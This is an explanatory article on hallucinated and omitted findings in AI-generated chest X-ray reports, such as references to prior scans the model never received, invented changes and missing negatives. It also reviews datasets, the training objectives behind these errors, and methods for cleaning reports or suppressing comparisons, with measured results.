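# Hallucinated and omitted findings in AI-written radiology reports: stale comparisons, invented changes and missing negatives

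## What a radiology report contains and how a model learns to write one

A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of a medical scan, addressed to the doctor who asked for it. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, can draft such reports fluently, but the same kinds of errors recur across models. A draft may refer to an earlier scan that the model never received, or describe a change that the images do not support. It may also include an abnormality that is not on the image, leave out one that is, or omit a normal finding that a radiologist would have stated. Most of the research concerns chest X-rays, because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of them together with their reports. Much of the problem originates in those reports, because radiologists wrote them for other doctors and had more information than most models get.

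### The parts of a report

A typical report opens with the indication, which is the reason for the scan, such as a cough or a check on a newly placed tube. The technique section describes how the scan was done, including which views the radiographer took. The comparison section lists any prior studies (earlier scans of the same patient, with their reports) that the radiologist consulted. The two main sections follow: the findings describe what is on the scan, and the impression gives the radiologist's conclusion. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* gives much the same format, but radiologists follow it less strictly in everyday practice. In *CheXpert Plus*, Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) divided 187,711 reports into sections and found the radiologists' headings so inconsistent that they had to allow for eleven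 different ones.

*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes the findings section as covering normal findings, disease, fractures and devices such as tubes, with location, severity and any change from earlier exams. Statements about change therefore appear in the same paragraph, and often the same sentence, as statements about the current image.

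Most models write only the findings section. The impression often rests on the patient's history as well as the image (Gulluk and Gevaert, 2026, *SemEnrich*), so a model that receives only the image has little to base an impression on. In September 2026, the public ranking ReXrank listed 29 models that write findings and nine that write both sections (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Practice Matters*).

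### Why radiologists look at earlier scans

A single X-ray shows the chest at one moment. Fluid that has been around the lung for months can look identical to fluid that appeared overnight, but the two call for different responses.

Işık and Eren (2026), in *Symmetric Siamese Networks for Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Change Detection*, measured how much the earlier image adds. They used data from 14,043 patients with two frontal X-rays up to 180 days apart, and trained one network on both images and another of the same design on the later image entered twice. Both networks had to separate findings that had cleared up from findings that were absent on both dates. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the network with both images scored between 0.69 and 0.87, and the network without the earlier image scored between 0.49 and 0.60. The network without the earlier image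 also scored near chance (0.45 to 0.53) at telling new findings from old ones. This suggests that the latest image alone gives a network almost no information about what has changed. The labels came from the wording of reports, and "absent" mostly meant that the report did not mention the finding, so strictly the experiment concerns changes in what radiologists reported.

Professional bodies treat comparison with earlier imaging as part of reporting. The American College of Radiology wants it in the report "when appropriate and available". The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) states that whoever writes the new report should have access to the patient's earlier images and reports.

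### Why reports state what is absent

Reports also contain negatives, such as "no pneumothorax". A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. It can collapse the lung, and the American College of Radiology lists it among the findings that may need immediate action. A doctor who has just put a needle into a patient's chest wants to read that the radiologist looked for one and found none.

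Omitting a normal finding is a poor substitute for stating it, because readers interpret the omission differently. In a survey in *Opinions, Views, and Expectations Concerning the Radiology Report*, 63% of clinicians and 43% of radiologists agreed that if a report does not mention an organ, the radiologist has not looked at it closely, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The review *Radiology reporting* cites a 2009 survey in which only 31% of hospital consultants thought "normal examination" was a sufficient report.

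There is no agreed list of negatives, though. The Royal College of Radiologists advises against listing irrelevant ones, which it says weaken a report and can lead to unnecessary tests. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* reviews six guidelines, of which five recommend comparison with prior studies but only three recommend reporting normal findings. Radiologists' habits differ too. Jeong and colleagues distinguish an exhaustive style, which covers every normal structure, from a minimal one, which reports only the important abnormalities. They also distinguish explicit negation ("no pleural effusion") from positive phrasing of the same information ("pleura appear normal"). Whether leaving out a particular negative is an error therefore depends on the patient, the clinical question and local custom.

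### The public collections

Four public collections supply most of the chest X-rays and reports that researchers use to train and test these models.

| Collection | Origin | Patients | Studies | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | One Boston hospital, 2011–2016 | 65,379 | 227,835 | 377,110 |
| CheXpert Plus | Stanford | 64,725 | 187,711 | 223,228 |
| ReXGradient-160K | 79 sites in three US health systems | 109,487 | 160,000 | 273,004 |
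| IU X-ray | Two Indiana hospital systems | about 4,000 | 3,955 | 7,470 |

MIMIC-CXR is the dataset that appears most often in this literature. In *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) identified patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department and collected all their chest X-rays from the study period. To protect privacy, they replaced names and dates with three underscores, so many comparisons in the reports lack a date, such as a wire that is "unchanged from ___".

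In CheXpert Plus, almost every report has an impression and 178,893 have a comparison section, but only 47,328, about a quarter, have a separate findings section. The collection's labels also give an idea of how often radiologists leave out a negative. An automatic labeller run by Chambon and colleagues marked pneumothorax as present for 8.7% of images, explicitly absent for 25.2%, uncertain for 1.4% and not mentioned in the report for the remaining 64.7%.

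*ReXGradient-160K* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) drew on many hospitals because most earlier collections came from a single institution, which makes it hard to tell whether a model works elsewhere. The team used the language model GPT-4o to split the reports into indication, comparison, findings and impression. IU X-ray is much smaller and older, with 3,955 reports according to *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*. It has roughly one report per patient, so there are almost no earlier scans to give a model, even where the radiologist had one.

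### How the model works

The usual model has three parts. An image encoder turns the X-ray into lists of numbers, an adapter converts those lists into a form the language model can take as input, and the language model writes the text. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (Muñiz-De-León, Rosales-de-Golferichs and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that is easy to follow. Its encoder divides the X-ray, shrunk to 512 by 512 pixels, into 1,024 square patches and produces a list of numbers for each. The adapter is a single linear layer, and the language model is GPT-2, an old, small model with 124 million parameters. Recent systems have the same three parts but use far larger language models.

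Training consists of predicting the next word of real reports. (Strictly the unit is a token, a word or piece of a word.) Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is everything the model receives, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the radiologist's text, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to $y_t$. The sum is small when the model assigns high probability to the words the radiologist wrote. During training, the preceding words always come from the real report. When the trained model writes a draft, the preceding words are its own, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything after it.

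The formula does not measure whether a sentence is true of the image. Suppose that, among training reports with similar images that contain the words "The mediastinal contours are" (the outline of the structures between the lungs), half continue with "unchanged", 30% with "normal" and 20% with "unremarkable". If the model's input does not help it tell these reports apart, the sum is smallest when the model gives these words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A program that always picks the most likely word will then write "unchanged" for every such image. The radiologists who wrote "unchanged" each had an earlier scan to compare, whereas the model has learned that the word is common in that position. By a keyword count, about three quarters of the reports in the training collection contain words of this kind.

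Models learn omissions from reports in the same way. If most reports on a certain type of image leave out "no pneumothorax", the most likely draft will too. Radiologists also leave out some visible abnormalities because they are minor, long known or missed. These gaps are omission noise, and next-word training rewards the model for reproducing them.

### What the radiologist had and the model lacks

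Johnson and colleagues report that the radiologists behind MIMIC-CXR had a short text with the patient's underlying condition, the reason for the exam and the earlier imaging. Their workstations let them view old and new scans side by side and adjust the contrast. Before releasing the dataset, the researchers removed the segment of clinical information that the hospital's records system had added to each report, so the released reports contain the radiologists' conclusions but lack some of the information behind them.

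The model of Muñiz-De-León and colleagues receives a single frontal image, with no patient history or prior study. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* reports that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view, and that access to patient history and earlier exams has improved radiologists' readings. Since one report covers all the images of a study, a model trained on the frontal view alone will sometimes have to predict a finding that only the side view showed, which trains it to write things its input does not contain.

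Newer systems close part of the gap. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026), the model UniRG-CXR receives the new image, the indication, any comparison text, and the latest earlier frontal image with its report. Sharma and colleagues add the side view, and Kang and colleagues supply up to two earlier studies, though some patients have none. But tests on the current exam alone are still common. Jeong and colleagues tested nine open models that way in 2026 and included the comparison section in the text they supplied, so a model could receive a line naming an earlier scan without the scan itself.

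### An invented example

The following report and draft are invented. The patient has never had a chest X-ray before, and the model received one frontal image and no text from the patient's record.

| Section | Radiologist's report | Model's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | Cough and fever for three days. | |
| Technique | Single frontal view. | |
| Comparison | None. | |
| Findings | Patchy opacity in the right lower lung. Small nodule in the left upper lung. Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | Comparison is made with the prior radiograph. The opacity in the right lower lung has worsened. Small left pleural effusion. Heart size is normal. |
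| Impression | Probable pneumonia in the right lower lung. Left upper lung nodule; CT recommended. | |

The draft's first sentence is a stale comparison: a reference to a prior study with no such study at hand to support it. Such phrases are usually left over from training reports, though a model that receives an old report can also copy them from there. "Has worsened" is an invented change statement, a claim that a finding is new, worse, better or unchanged which the available scans do not support. The pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, is an invented finding, since the image shows none. The nodule is an omitted abnormality: it is on the image and missing from the draft. The draft also lacks "no pneumothorax", and that is a missing negative, silence about an absent abnormality whose absence a radiologist would state. (When the Royal College of Radiologists warns of "missed negatives"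 it means a proofreading slip, a sentence that has lost its "no".)

The first two errors often occur together. "No interval change", written with no prior study, is both a stale comparison and an invented change statement, and so is "has worsened" in the example. But a model that does receive an earlier scan can still invent a change without making a stale comparison, for example by calling an opacity worse when the two images show it unchanged.

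Real drafts look much like this one. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) shows a MIMIC-CXR report beside the output of three earlier report-writing programs. The radiologist had compared the heart's outline with the prior radiograph and found it unchanged. One program wrote that the mediastinal and hilar contours "are unchanged" and another wrote that the cardiac and mediastinal silhouettes "are stable", though neither had an earlier image to compare.

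The harm such a word does depends on what it describes. In its grading instructions, *FineRadScore* (2024) lists calling a consolidation (a filled-in area of lung) stable when there is no comparison among the errors that would not change the patient's care. That rating is too lenient for a finding like the nodule in the example, because a doctor who reads that a nodule is stable may reasonably skip the CT scan that a nodule seen for the first time calls for.

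## References to earlier scans the model was never given

Models learn to write stale comparisons from reports by radiologists who had earlier scans to compare. Researchers first tried to fix this by removing the comparisons from the reports before training.

### How many training reports contain a comparison

Ramesh and colleagues looked through MIMIC-CXR reports by hand and concluded that references to earlier scans are variations on 18 words. At least one of the 18 appears in 173,822 reports, or 76.3% of the collection. The eight commonest are:

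| Word | Reports containing it | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| change | 105,244 | 46.2% |
| unchanged | 65,037 | 28.5% |
| prior | 56,572 | 24.8% |
| stable | 43,340 | 19.0% |
| interval | 42,124 | 18.5% |
| previous | 34,155 | 15.0% |
| again | 25,257 | 11.1% |
| increased | 25,163 | 11.0% |

"Interval" means the time between two scans, as in "no interval change".

76.3% is too high an estimate of how many reports make a comparison. "Change" often describes the effect of a disease, as in "emphysematous changes", which are lung damage from emphysema, or "degenerative changes", which are wear in the spine. Ramesh and colleagues asked a physician which uses of the word were real comparisons, but the 76.3% covers every report containing one of the 18 words. Other words on the list are also ambiguous. "Increased" lung markings may be more prominent than normal, and "prior" can refer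 to an earlier operation.

*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) used a list of 43 word fragments to count references to earlier scans in 165 AI-written reports, and compared the results with radiologists' own counts. The two counts agreed for 135 reports, and the list's count was higher for 22 of the other 30. The list averaged 0.76 references per report and the radiologists averaged 0.63, so the list overcounted by about a fifth. One of the fragments is "lower", which also matches sentences about the lower part of a lung.

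Word lists miss comparisons too. A sentence saying that a tube has moved since the last scan, for example, may contain none of the usual words. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) tested several labelling methods on 1,975 physician-labelled sentences from 500 MIMIC-CXR reports. An older labeller, which uses a fixed vocabulary and rules, found only 71.2% of the comparisons, though 98.5% of the sentences it flagged were correct. The language model Llama 3.3 found 96.8% of the comparisons, and 91.4% of the sentences it flagged were correct.

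The older labeller provides a second estimate. According to *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision-Language Processing* (2023), around 40% of reports in the whole MIMIC-CXR collection have one of its labels for how a finding has progressed. This is probably too low, because the labeller misses more than a quarter of comparisons and its labels cover only a fixed set of findings. The true share is therefore likely to be between 40% and 76%.

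### Why training rewards comparisons

A small calculation shows what a model learns from such reports. Consider the point in a report where the radiologist describes the heart, and either compares it with an earlier scan or does not. Let $r$ be the share of training reports that compare, and $q$ the probability that the model gives to comparing. If nothing in the model's input shows which patients had an earlier scan, the model has to use the same $q$ for all of them. Its average loss (the quantity that training minimises) at this point is

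$$L(q) = -r\log q-(1-r)\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is $-r/q+(1-r)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q=r$, and the loss rises on either side. The model with the lowest loss therefore gives comparisons a probability equal to their share of the training reports, the base rate.

Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, report that 64.2% of their MIMIC-CXR training samples have a prior study. Suppose that three quarters of the radiologists who had one compared the heart with it, and that nobody else did (the three quarters is an invented figure). Then $r$ is 0.64 × 0.75, or 0.48, and the loss depends on $q$ as follows, using natural logarithms:

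| Model's probability of comparing | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.22 |
| 0.05 | 1.46 |
| 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.25 |

A model given only one image should never compare it with an earlier scan. But training pushes the model towards making such comparisons, because a model that almost never makes them has three times the loss of one that makes them about half the time.

If the input shows whether a prior study exists, the model can use a probability of 0.75 for patients who have one and 0 for the rest, which lowers its average loss to 0.36. Training will therefore favour using any clue about whether an earlier scan exists. MAIRA-2 receives such a clue in the report's comparison section. The image may also contain weaker clues. A patient with a breathing tube or wires from heart surgery has probably had a chest X-ray before, so a model could learn to make comparisons more often when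 these are visible.

The way the program picks its words also affects how often comparisons appear in the drafts. If it draws words at random according to their probabilities, comparisons appear at about the base rate. If it always takes the most likely option, it writes a comparison every time the probability is 0.55 but never when it is 0.48. Stale comparisons should then occur mostly with images that resemble those of frequently scanned patients, and the overall rate can be above or below the base rate.

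Standard tests do little to discourage models from referring to scans they were never given. In the MIMIC-CXR test set that Bannur and colleagues used, 88.6% of samples have a prior study, so the radiologists who wrote those reports could usually compare the new scan with an earlier one. A model given a single image can therefore guess "unchanged" and often match the radiologist's wording, which raises its score on metrics based on matching words.

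### How often models write them

*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) includes an early measurement of this error. Its model RadTex, which had 360 million parameters and was trained on MIMIC-CXR, referred to earlier studies in 43.0% of its reports. The real rate was probably higher, because the count seems to have covered only sentences containing "prior" or "compar" and so would have missed "unchanged" and "stable". RadTex is old, but newer models still make the error.

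In 2025, Kang and colleagues measured how often such references appear, using MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model from Google. They trained one version to write reports from a single image, with no earlier scan, and searched its output for 33 words and phrases such as "new", "stable" and "compared to". At least one of these terms appeared in 22.9% of its findings sections and 43.8% of its impressions. The higher rate in impressions is unsurprising, since radiologists often use the impression to say what has changed. Some of the terms, such as "recent", can also appear without referring to an earlier scan, so these rates are probably somewhat too high.

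The same experiment supports the explanation above. Kang and colleagues trained a second version with the clinical context, including any prior studies, then tested both versions without context. The second version used the 33 terms in 10.7% of findings and 25.8% of impressions. It had evidently learned, but only partly, to connect comparisons with the presence of an earlier study.

Other recent evidence is less precise. *Automatic Fine-grained Segmentation-assisted Report Generation* (Jonske, Seibold and colleagues, 2025) describes a "strong propensity to reference non-existent prior studies" in models built on LLaVA, a widely used open design, but gives no rate. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on single frontal images and found unsupported information in 0.3% to 17.4% of reports, but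 those figures also include made-up side views, patient histories and measurements.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the highest rate in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, from a test of two models on only 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China. The models received no earlier scans. Two physicians found unsupported comparisons in 20 of the 22 reports from the baseline model and in nine of the 22 from the new one, RG-MVR, which weighs retrieved reports against the image. The team calls the review exploratory, not a formal blinded study, and could not confirm which files the physicians had seen. RG-MVR had trained on reports from Boston, so it may well have reused that hospital's phrases in the Dalian reports. One of its sample reports for a MIMIC-CXR image also ends with "Hilar contours are stable" (the hila are the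 areas where vessels and airways enter the lungs).

These rates cannot show whether the problem is shrinking, because each team used different patients and a different way of counting.

### What a false comparison does to a report

"Cardiac size is unchanged" is useful to a doctor who has the previous report. Without an earlier report, the doctor cannot tell from this sentence whether the heart is normal or badly enlarged. A stale comparison of this kind is therefore an omission as well as an invention, because "unchanged" replaces the word that would have described the heart. Radiologists sometimes include both the comparison and the description. In one report that Fan and colleagues reproduce, the outlines of the heart and mediastinum are "stable and unremarkable", and a reader who has no earlier scan can still understand "unremarkable".

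A false "stable" can also delay care, both for the nodule in the invented example and for fluid around the lung (an effusion). If the patient has never been X-rayed before, a doctor who reads that an effusion is stable may wrongly assume that a colleague has already investigated it, and so put off finding the cause.

A false "new" misleads in the opposite direction. Kang and colleagues reproduce a radiologist's report that describes a pneumothorax as "new from prior exam" in a patient who had just had fluid drained from the chest. The word "new" is useful there because it suggests that the drainage caused the pneumothorax. A model that wrote the same words from one image would suggest the same cause without any evidence of when the air appeared.

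Another risk arises when the patient has earlier scans that the model did not receive. The draft looks as though someone has compared the scans, and some of its guesses will be right by luck. A radiologist checking the draft quickly has less reason to open the old images. All of these harms are inferred from how doctors use reports. The studies above counted phrases in drafts and did not follow what happened to patients.

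### Rewriting or deleting: FilBERT and GILBERT

Ramesh and colleagues tried two ways of automatically removing comparisons from the training reports. For both, they first chose 103 reports that covered all the keywords and edited the comparisons out by hand. They used 80% of these for training and the rest, about 20 reports, for testing.

The first method used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite the sentences, with 29 worked examples in its instructions. Rewriting every sentence in MIMIC-CXR would have cost an estimated $92,000, so the team added a cheaper filter called FilBERT, a small language model already trained on biomedical text. FilBERT flags sentences that refer to an earlier scan, and it was right 90.7% of the time. Having GPT-3 rewrite only the flagged sentences cut the estimate to $16,560.

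The second method, GILBERT, starts from the same small model but labels every word KEEP or REMOVE instead of rewriting the text. The program then deletes the words labelled REMOVE. In "hilar prominence suggestive of pulmonary hypertension, unchanged", it deletes only "unchanged".

To compare the methods, the team checked which words each had removed against the words the human editors had removed. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method removes most of the words it should and few others. GILBERT scored 0.84, and FilBERT with GPT-3 scored 0.56. One of their examples shows why the gap overstates GILBERT's advantage:

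| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Radiologist | There is again seen moderate congestive heart failure with increased vascular cephalization, stable. |
| Human editor | There is seen moderate congestive heart failure with vascular cephalization. |
| FilBERT and GPT-3 | Moderate congestive heart failure with increased vascular cephalization. |
| GILBERT | There is seen moderate congestive heart failure vascular cephalization. |

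Vascular cephalization is a widening of the vessels in the upper lungs, a sign of heart failure. GPT-3's one real mistake was keeping "increased", but it also lost marks for dropping "There is seen", which doesn't affect the meaning. GILBERT wrongly deleted "with", which left the sentence ungrammatical. A score that compares only deletions will favour GILBERT, because deleting words is all it does.

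The team chose GILBERT because it scored higher and cost less, and ran it on 226,759 reports. They called the result MIMIC-PRO, for "prior references omitted"; the public release goes by the name CXR-PRO. The number of keywords fell from 259,376 to 82,074, a drop of 68%. Some of the remaining words are harmless, such as the "changes" of emphysema. But 12,956 of 30,915 uses of "unchanged" survived, and so did 9,191 of 23,837 uses of "stable". Those two words seldom mean anything except a comparison, so a model that trains on MIMIC-PRO still sees thousands of them. (These totals evidently cover less text than the 76.3% does, since "change" occurs 58,213 times here but in 105,244 reports there.)

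### Why deletion loses information

The team also needed test reports without comparisons, so a radiologist and two medical students edited the standard test set of 2,192 images and reports. Under their instructions, they could delete phrases such as "no interval change from prior CT", but had to replace phrases such as "heart size is stable" with a description of the heart as it is now, such as "heart size is abnormal".

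GILBERT cannot make that second kind of edit. It can delete "stable" and leave a fragment, or delete the whole sentence and leave nothing about the heart. Ramesh and colleagues found fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." in MIMIC-PRO. GPT-3 can write a proper sentence, but it had only the text, which does not include the heart's size. "Heart size is normal" would be a guess, and a wrong guess would put a false finding into the training data. Only someone who looks at the image, or at an older report that gives the size, can replace "stable" correctly.

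Deleting comparisons therefore turns some of them into omissions. If a report described an enlarged heart only as "stable", the model trains on an image of an enlarged heart and a cleaned report that doesn't mention the heart. This adds to the omissions already in the data.

Deleting comparison words can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Wang and colleagues give "No larger pleural effusions" as an example of a comparison. A patient with that report may well have an effusion that has stayed the same size, but deleting "larger" leaves "No pleural effusions", which means the patient has none.

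### Retraining on cleaned reports

Ramesh and colleagues used MIMIC-PRO to retrain CXR-RePaiR, an existing report-generation program, and named the new version CXR-ReDonE. The program compares the image with sentences from a collection of real reports and returns the best matches, rather than composing text word by word. If the collection hasn't been cleaned, the program can return stale comparisons, because the best match for an enlarged heart may be a sentence saying that the heart "remains" enlarged. Cleaning removes such sentences from the collection, except for those that GILBERT missed.

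The retrained program scored slightly higher on the edited test reports. In the best set-ups, its BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning with a language model, rose from 0.2292 to 0.2351. Its RadGraph-F1, which measures agreement with the radiologist's report on clinical entities, rose from 0.1083 to 0.1112. These are relative gains of under 3%, though they appeared in all four set-ups the team tried. They are also hard to interpret because the test reports contained no comparisons, so a program that returns fewer comparisons matches them more closely even if it recognises disease no better. The team supports the drop in stale comparisons itself with sample reports.

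Quigley and colleagues used a word search to find training sentences that referred to earlier studies, deleted them, and retrained RadTex from scratch. The share of its reports that referred to earlier studies fell by 99.8%, from 43.0% to about 0.1%. CheXpert F1, which measures agreement with the radiologist's report on a set of disease labels, fell by 4.0%.

The loss occurs because deleting a whole sentence also deletes its findings. Ramesh and colleagues reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report in which one sentence begins with a comparison to the prior radiograph and then describes an opacity consistent with pneumonia. Another sentence calls the heart slightly enlarged and "unchanged from the prior radiograph". Quigley and colleagues' rule would remove both sentences, so the model would train on a report missing the image's two main abnormalities. Quigley and colleagues suggest that rewriting sentences,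 as Ramesh and colleagues did with GPT-3, might reduce the loss.

The part of RadTex that reads the image did about equally well after training on either set of reports. In a separate test on nine disease labels, it scored 79.3 with the cleaned reports and 78.7 with the originals, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. So the damage seems to be more in what the model writes than in what it can recognise.

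The 99.8% figure is also too high, by an unknown amount, because Quigley and colleagues used the same word search to clean the reports and to count the errors. Any kind of comparison that the search missed in the training reports would also be missed in the count. A sample report from the final RadTex model, which trained on the cleaned reports, says that mediastinal contours "are stable in appearance" and mentions a "residual" effusion. Both phrases imply an earlier scan, but neither contains "prior" or "compar".

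Researchers were still cleaning reports in 2025, by then using language models to rewrite the whole text. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (2025), a paper on models that match images with text, includes its instructions to the language model, which are to remove all references to earlier reports and comparisons and to keep every statement that an abnormality is absent. This should avoid the broken sentences and protect the negatives. But the language model is given only the report, so it still cannot determine how large a "stable" heart is.

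### The case against cleaning

The main objection to removing comparisons from the training reports is that the model can then no longer describe real change. The comparisons in MIMIC-CXR were not errors, and doctors often order a new X-ray to check whether pneumonia is clearing. A model trained without such sentences has not learned to write them, so giving it an earlier scan later will not help much unless it is retrained. Radiologists then have to add the comparison themselves for the large share of hospital patients who have been scanned before.

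Removing references to earlier scans from training reports makes more sense when a program will only receive one scan, or when a collection has no earlier images. Such collections are common. MAIRA-2 can take a prior study as input, but only 26.5% of its training samples included one, partly because a large private collection from US hospitals had none.

The results of Kang and colleagues suggest that developers don't need to delete comparisons from training reports when earlier scans exist. Training with the context roughly halved the use of comparison words without removing any sentences. On tests without context, the model's agreement with the reference reports on diseases changed little. On the main test set, it rose from 40.2 to 40.6 out of 100 for findings and fell from 52.7 to 51.6 for impressions. RadTex achieved a much larger reduction by its own count, but with a worse trade-off.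 Instead of deleting comparisons, developers can supply the prior study, or suppress comparisons afterwards through preference training or by steering the model's internal state as it writes.

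## Suppressing references to missing scans in a model already trained

Retraining on cleaned reports is expensive, and developers often start from someone else's trained model. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues briefly trained an existing model further on pairs of reports. In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the model's internal state as it wrote, without changing its weights. Both methods reduced stale comparisons on at least one model, but some drafts also omitted real findings.

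### How preference training works

Preference training (DPO) uses two texts for the same image, one preferred to the other. Here both are versions of one radiologist's report: the original, with its comparisons, and an edited copy without them. Let $x$ be the model's input, $y_w$ the edited report and $y_l$ the original. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole report, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was before. Training minimises

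$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, here 0.1, sets how far the model must move before the loss levels off. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the edited report and halves that of the original, the bracket becomes $\log 4$ and the loss falls to 0.626.

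Next-word training on the edited reports would only raise the probability of the words in them. DPO also lowers the probability of the original wording. But its loss depends only on the relative probability of the two reports, so training can reduce the loss by making both less likely, as long as the original drops further. The lost probability may then go to sentences that are not true of the image.

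### Making the pairs with GPT-4

Banerjee and colleagues selected 20,000 MIMIC-CXR training reports containing the letters "compar", because such reports almost always include a comparison. GPT-4 then labelled each line by how much of it depended on an earlier scan.

| Label | Lines | Share | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58,178 | 54% | Kept | "Heart is enlarged" |
| Partial | 37,591 | 35% | Rewritten by GPT-4 | "Consolidation has worsened" becomes "Consolidation is present" |
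| All | 11,468 | 11% | Deleted | "Heart size is stable" |

The team instructed GPT-4 to prefer "partial" to "all", to keep as much information as possible. The instructions also included worked examples for any of 37 common comparison terms that appeared in the report. The team dropped 162 reports with malformed output and 32 with nothing left after editing, leaving 19,806 pairs. The PhysioNet repository distributes the original and edited sentences to researchers with approved access.

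GPT-4 worked from the text alone, so it had the same limitation as GPT-3 in the earlier cleaning work. One worked example changes "heart has enlarged" to "Heart is enlarged", although a heart can grow and still be a normal size. Where a line says only that the heart is stable, the preferred report does not mention the heart, and DPO trains the model to do the same.

### Giving less weight to unrelated lines

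Most lines in an original report have nothing to do with earlier scans. Banerjee and colleagues worried that the standard loss would also push down the probability of these correct lines, so they tried a weighted version. It replaces each log-probability $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ with

$$f(\pi,y,x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1})$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th line of the report. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for a line that GPT-4 labelled "partial" or "all", or for its rewritten version, and $\gamma$ for every other line. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the standard loss. Setting $\gamma=0$ ignores the unrelated lines completely.

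The standard loss penalizes unrelated lines less than this worry suggests, because they appear in both reports. Suppose both versions begin with "Heart is enlarged" and end with "No pneumothorax", and only the middle line differs. The first line follows the same input in both versions, so its two terms cancel exactly, whatever the value of $\gamma$. The last line's terms don't quite cancel, because a different sentence comes before it. So $\gamma$ matters only for lines after the first edit, where a positive $\gamma$ rewards the model for making "No pneumothorax" more likely after the edited line and less likely after a comparison.

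### What DPO changed

The model combined an image encoder with Llama 2, an old language model with 7 billion parameters, and had already been trained on MIMIC-CXR. Its input was the image plus any indication and comparison sections, so the text itself could prompt the model to make comparisons.

Banerjee and colleagues tested five versions on 1,383 studies and used their list of 43 word fragments to count comparisons. A radiologist or a trainee radiologist also read the five drafts for each of 33 studies, without knowing which version had produced each one. The readers counted comparisons and recorded whether each draft had a major error, meaning a difference from the radiologist's report that would probably affect the patient's care.

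| Version | Lines with a comparison, per report | Reports with a comparison | RadGraph-F1 | Lines with a comparison, readers' count | Drafts with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.34 | 51.6% | 0.201 | 0.97 | 64% |
| Next-word training on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 0.260 | 0.97 | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27.4% | 0.194 | 0.52 | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 20.9% | 0.175 | 0.30 | 85% |
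| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25.2% | 0.197 | 0.39 | 70% |

DPO cut comparisons to between a fifth and a third of their former number when counted with the word list, and to between a third and a half when counted by the readers. Between a fifth and just over a quarter of the drafts still contained at least one comparison by the word-list count.

The DPO version with the strongest suppression ($\gamma=0.5$) also had the most damage. Major errors appeared in 28 of its 33 drafts, compared with 21 before the training. Chance could explain some of that increase, but this was also the only one of the three DPO versions whose RadGraph-F1 fell significantly on the full test set.

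The weighting itself probably didn't cause this. If $\gamma$ were responsible, the 0.5 version should have fallen between the other two, but it was outside them on every measure in the table. The choice of stopping point is a more likely explanation. The team saved each model every 2,000 steps and tested the saved copy that ranked best on an average of accuracy and comparison count, so the 0.5 version may have gone further along the same trade-off. Repeating the training several times for each value of $\gamma$ would settle it. The experiment also gives little idea of how the method would affect a good model, because almost two thirds of the drafts had a major error even before DPO.

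### Would better data have been enough?

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that "data quality alone cannot reduce hallucinated prior exams". Their evidence is that the version given next-word training on the edited reports wrote nearly as many comparisons as before. But the edits left many references to earlier scans in place. By the team's own word list, 58,512 lines in the training set referred to an earlier scan before GPT-4's edits, and 23,169 (40%) still did afterwards. GPT-4 had labelled 10,583 of these lines "none" and rewritten the other 12,586 incompletely, leaving text such as "Findings show increased opacity".

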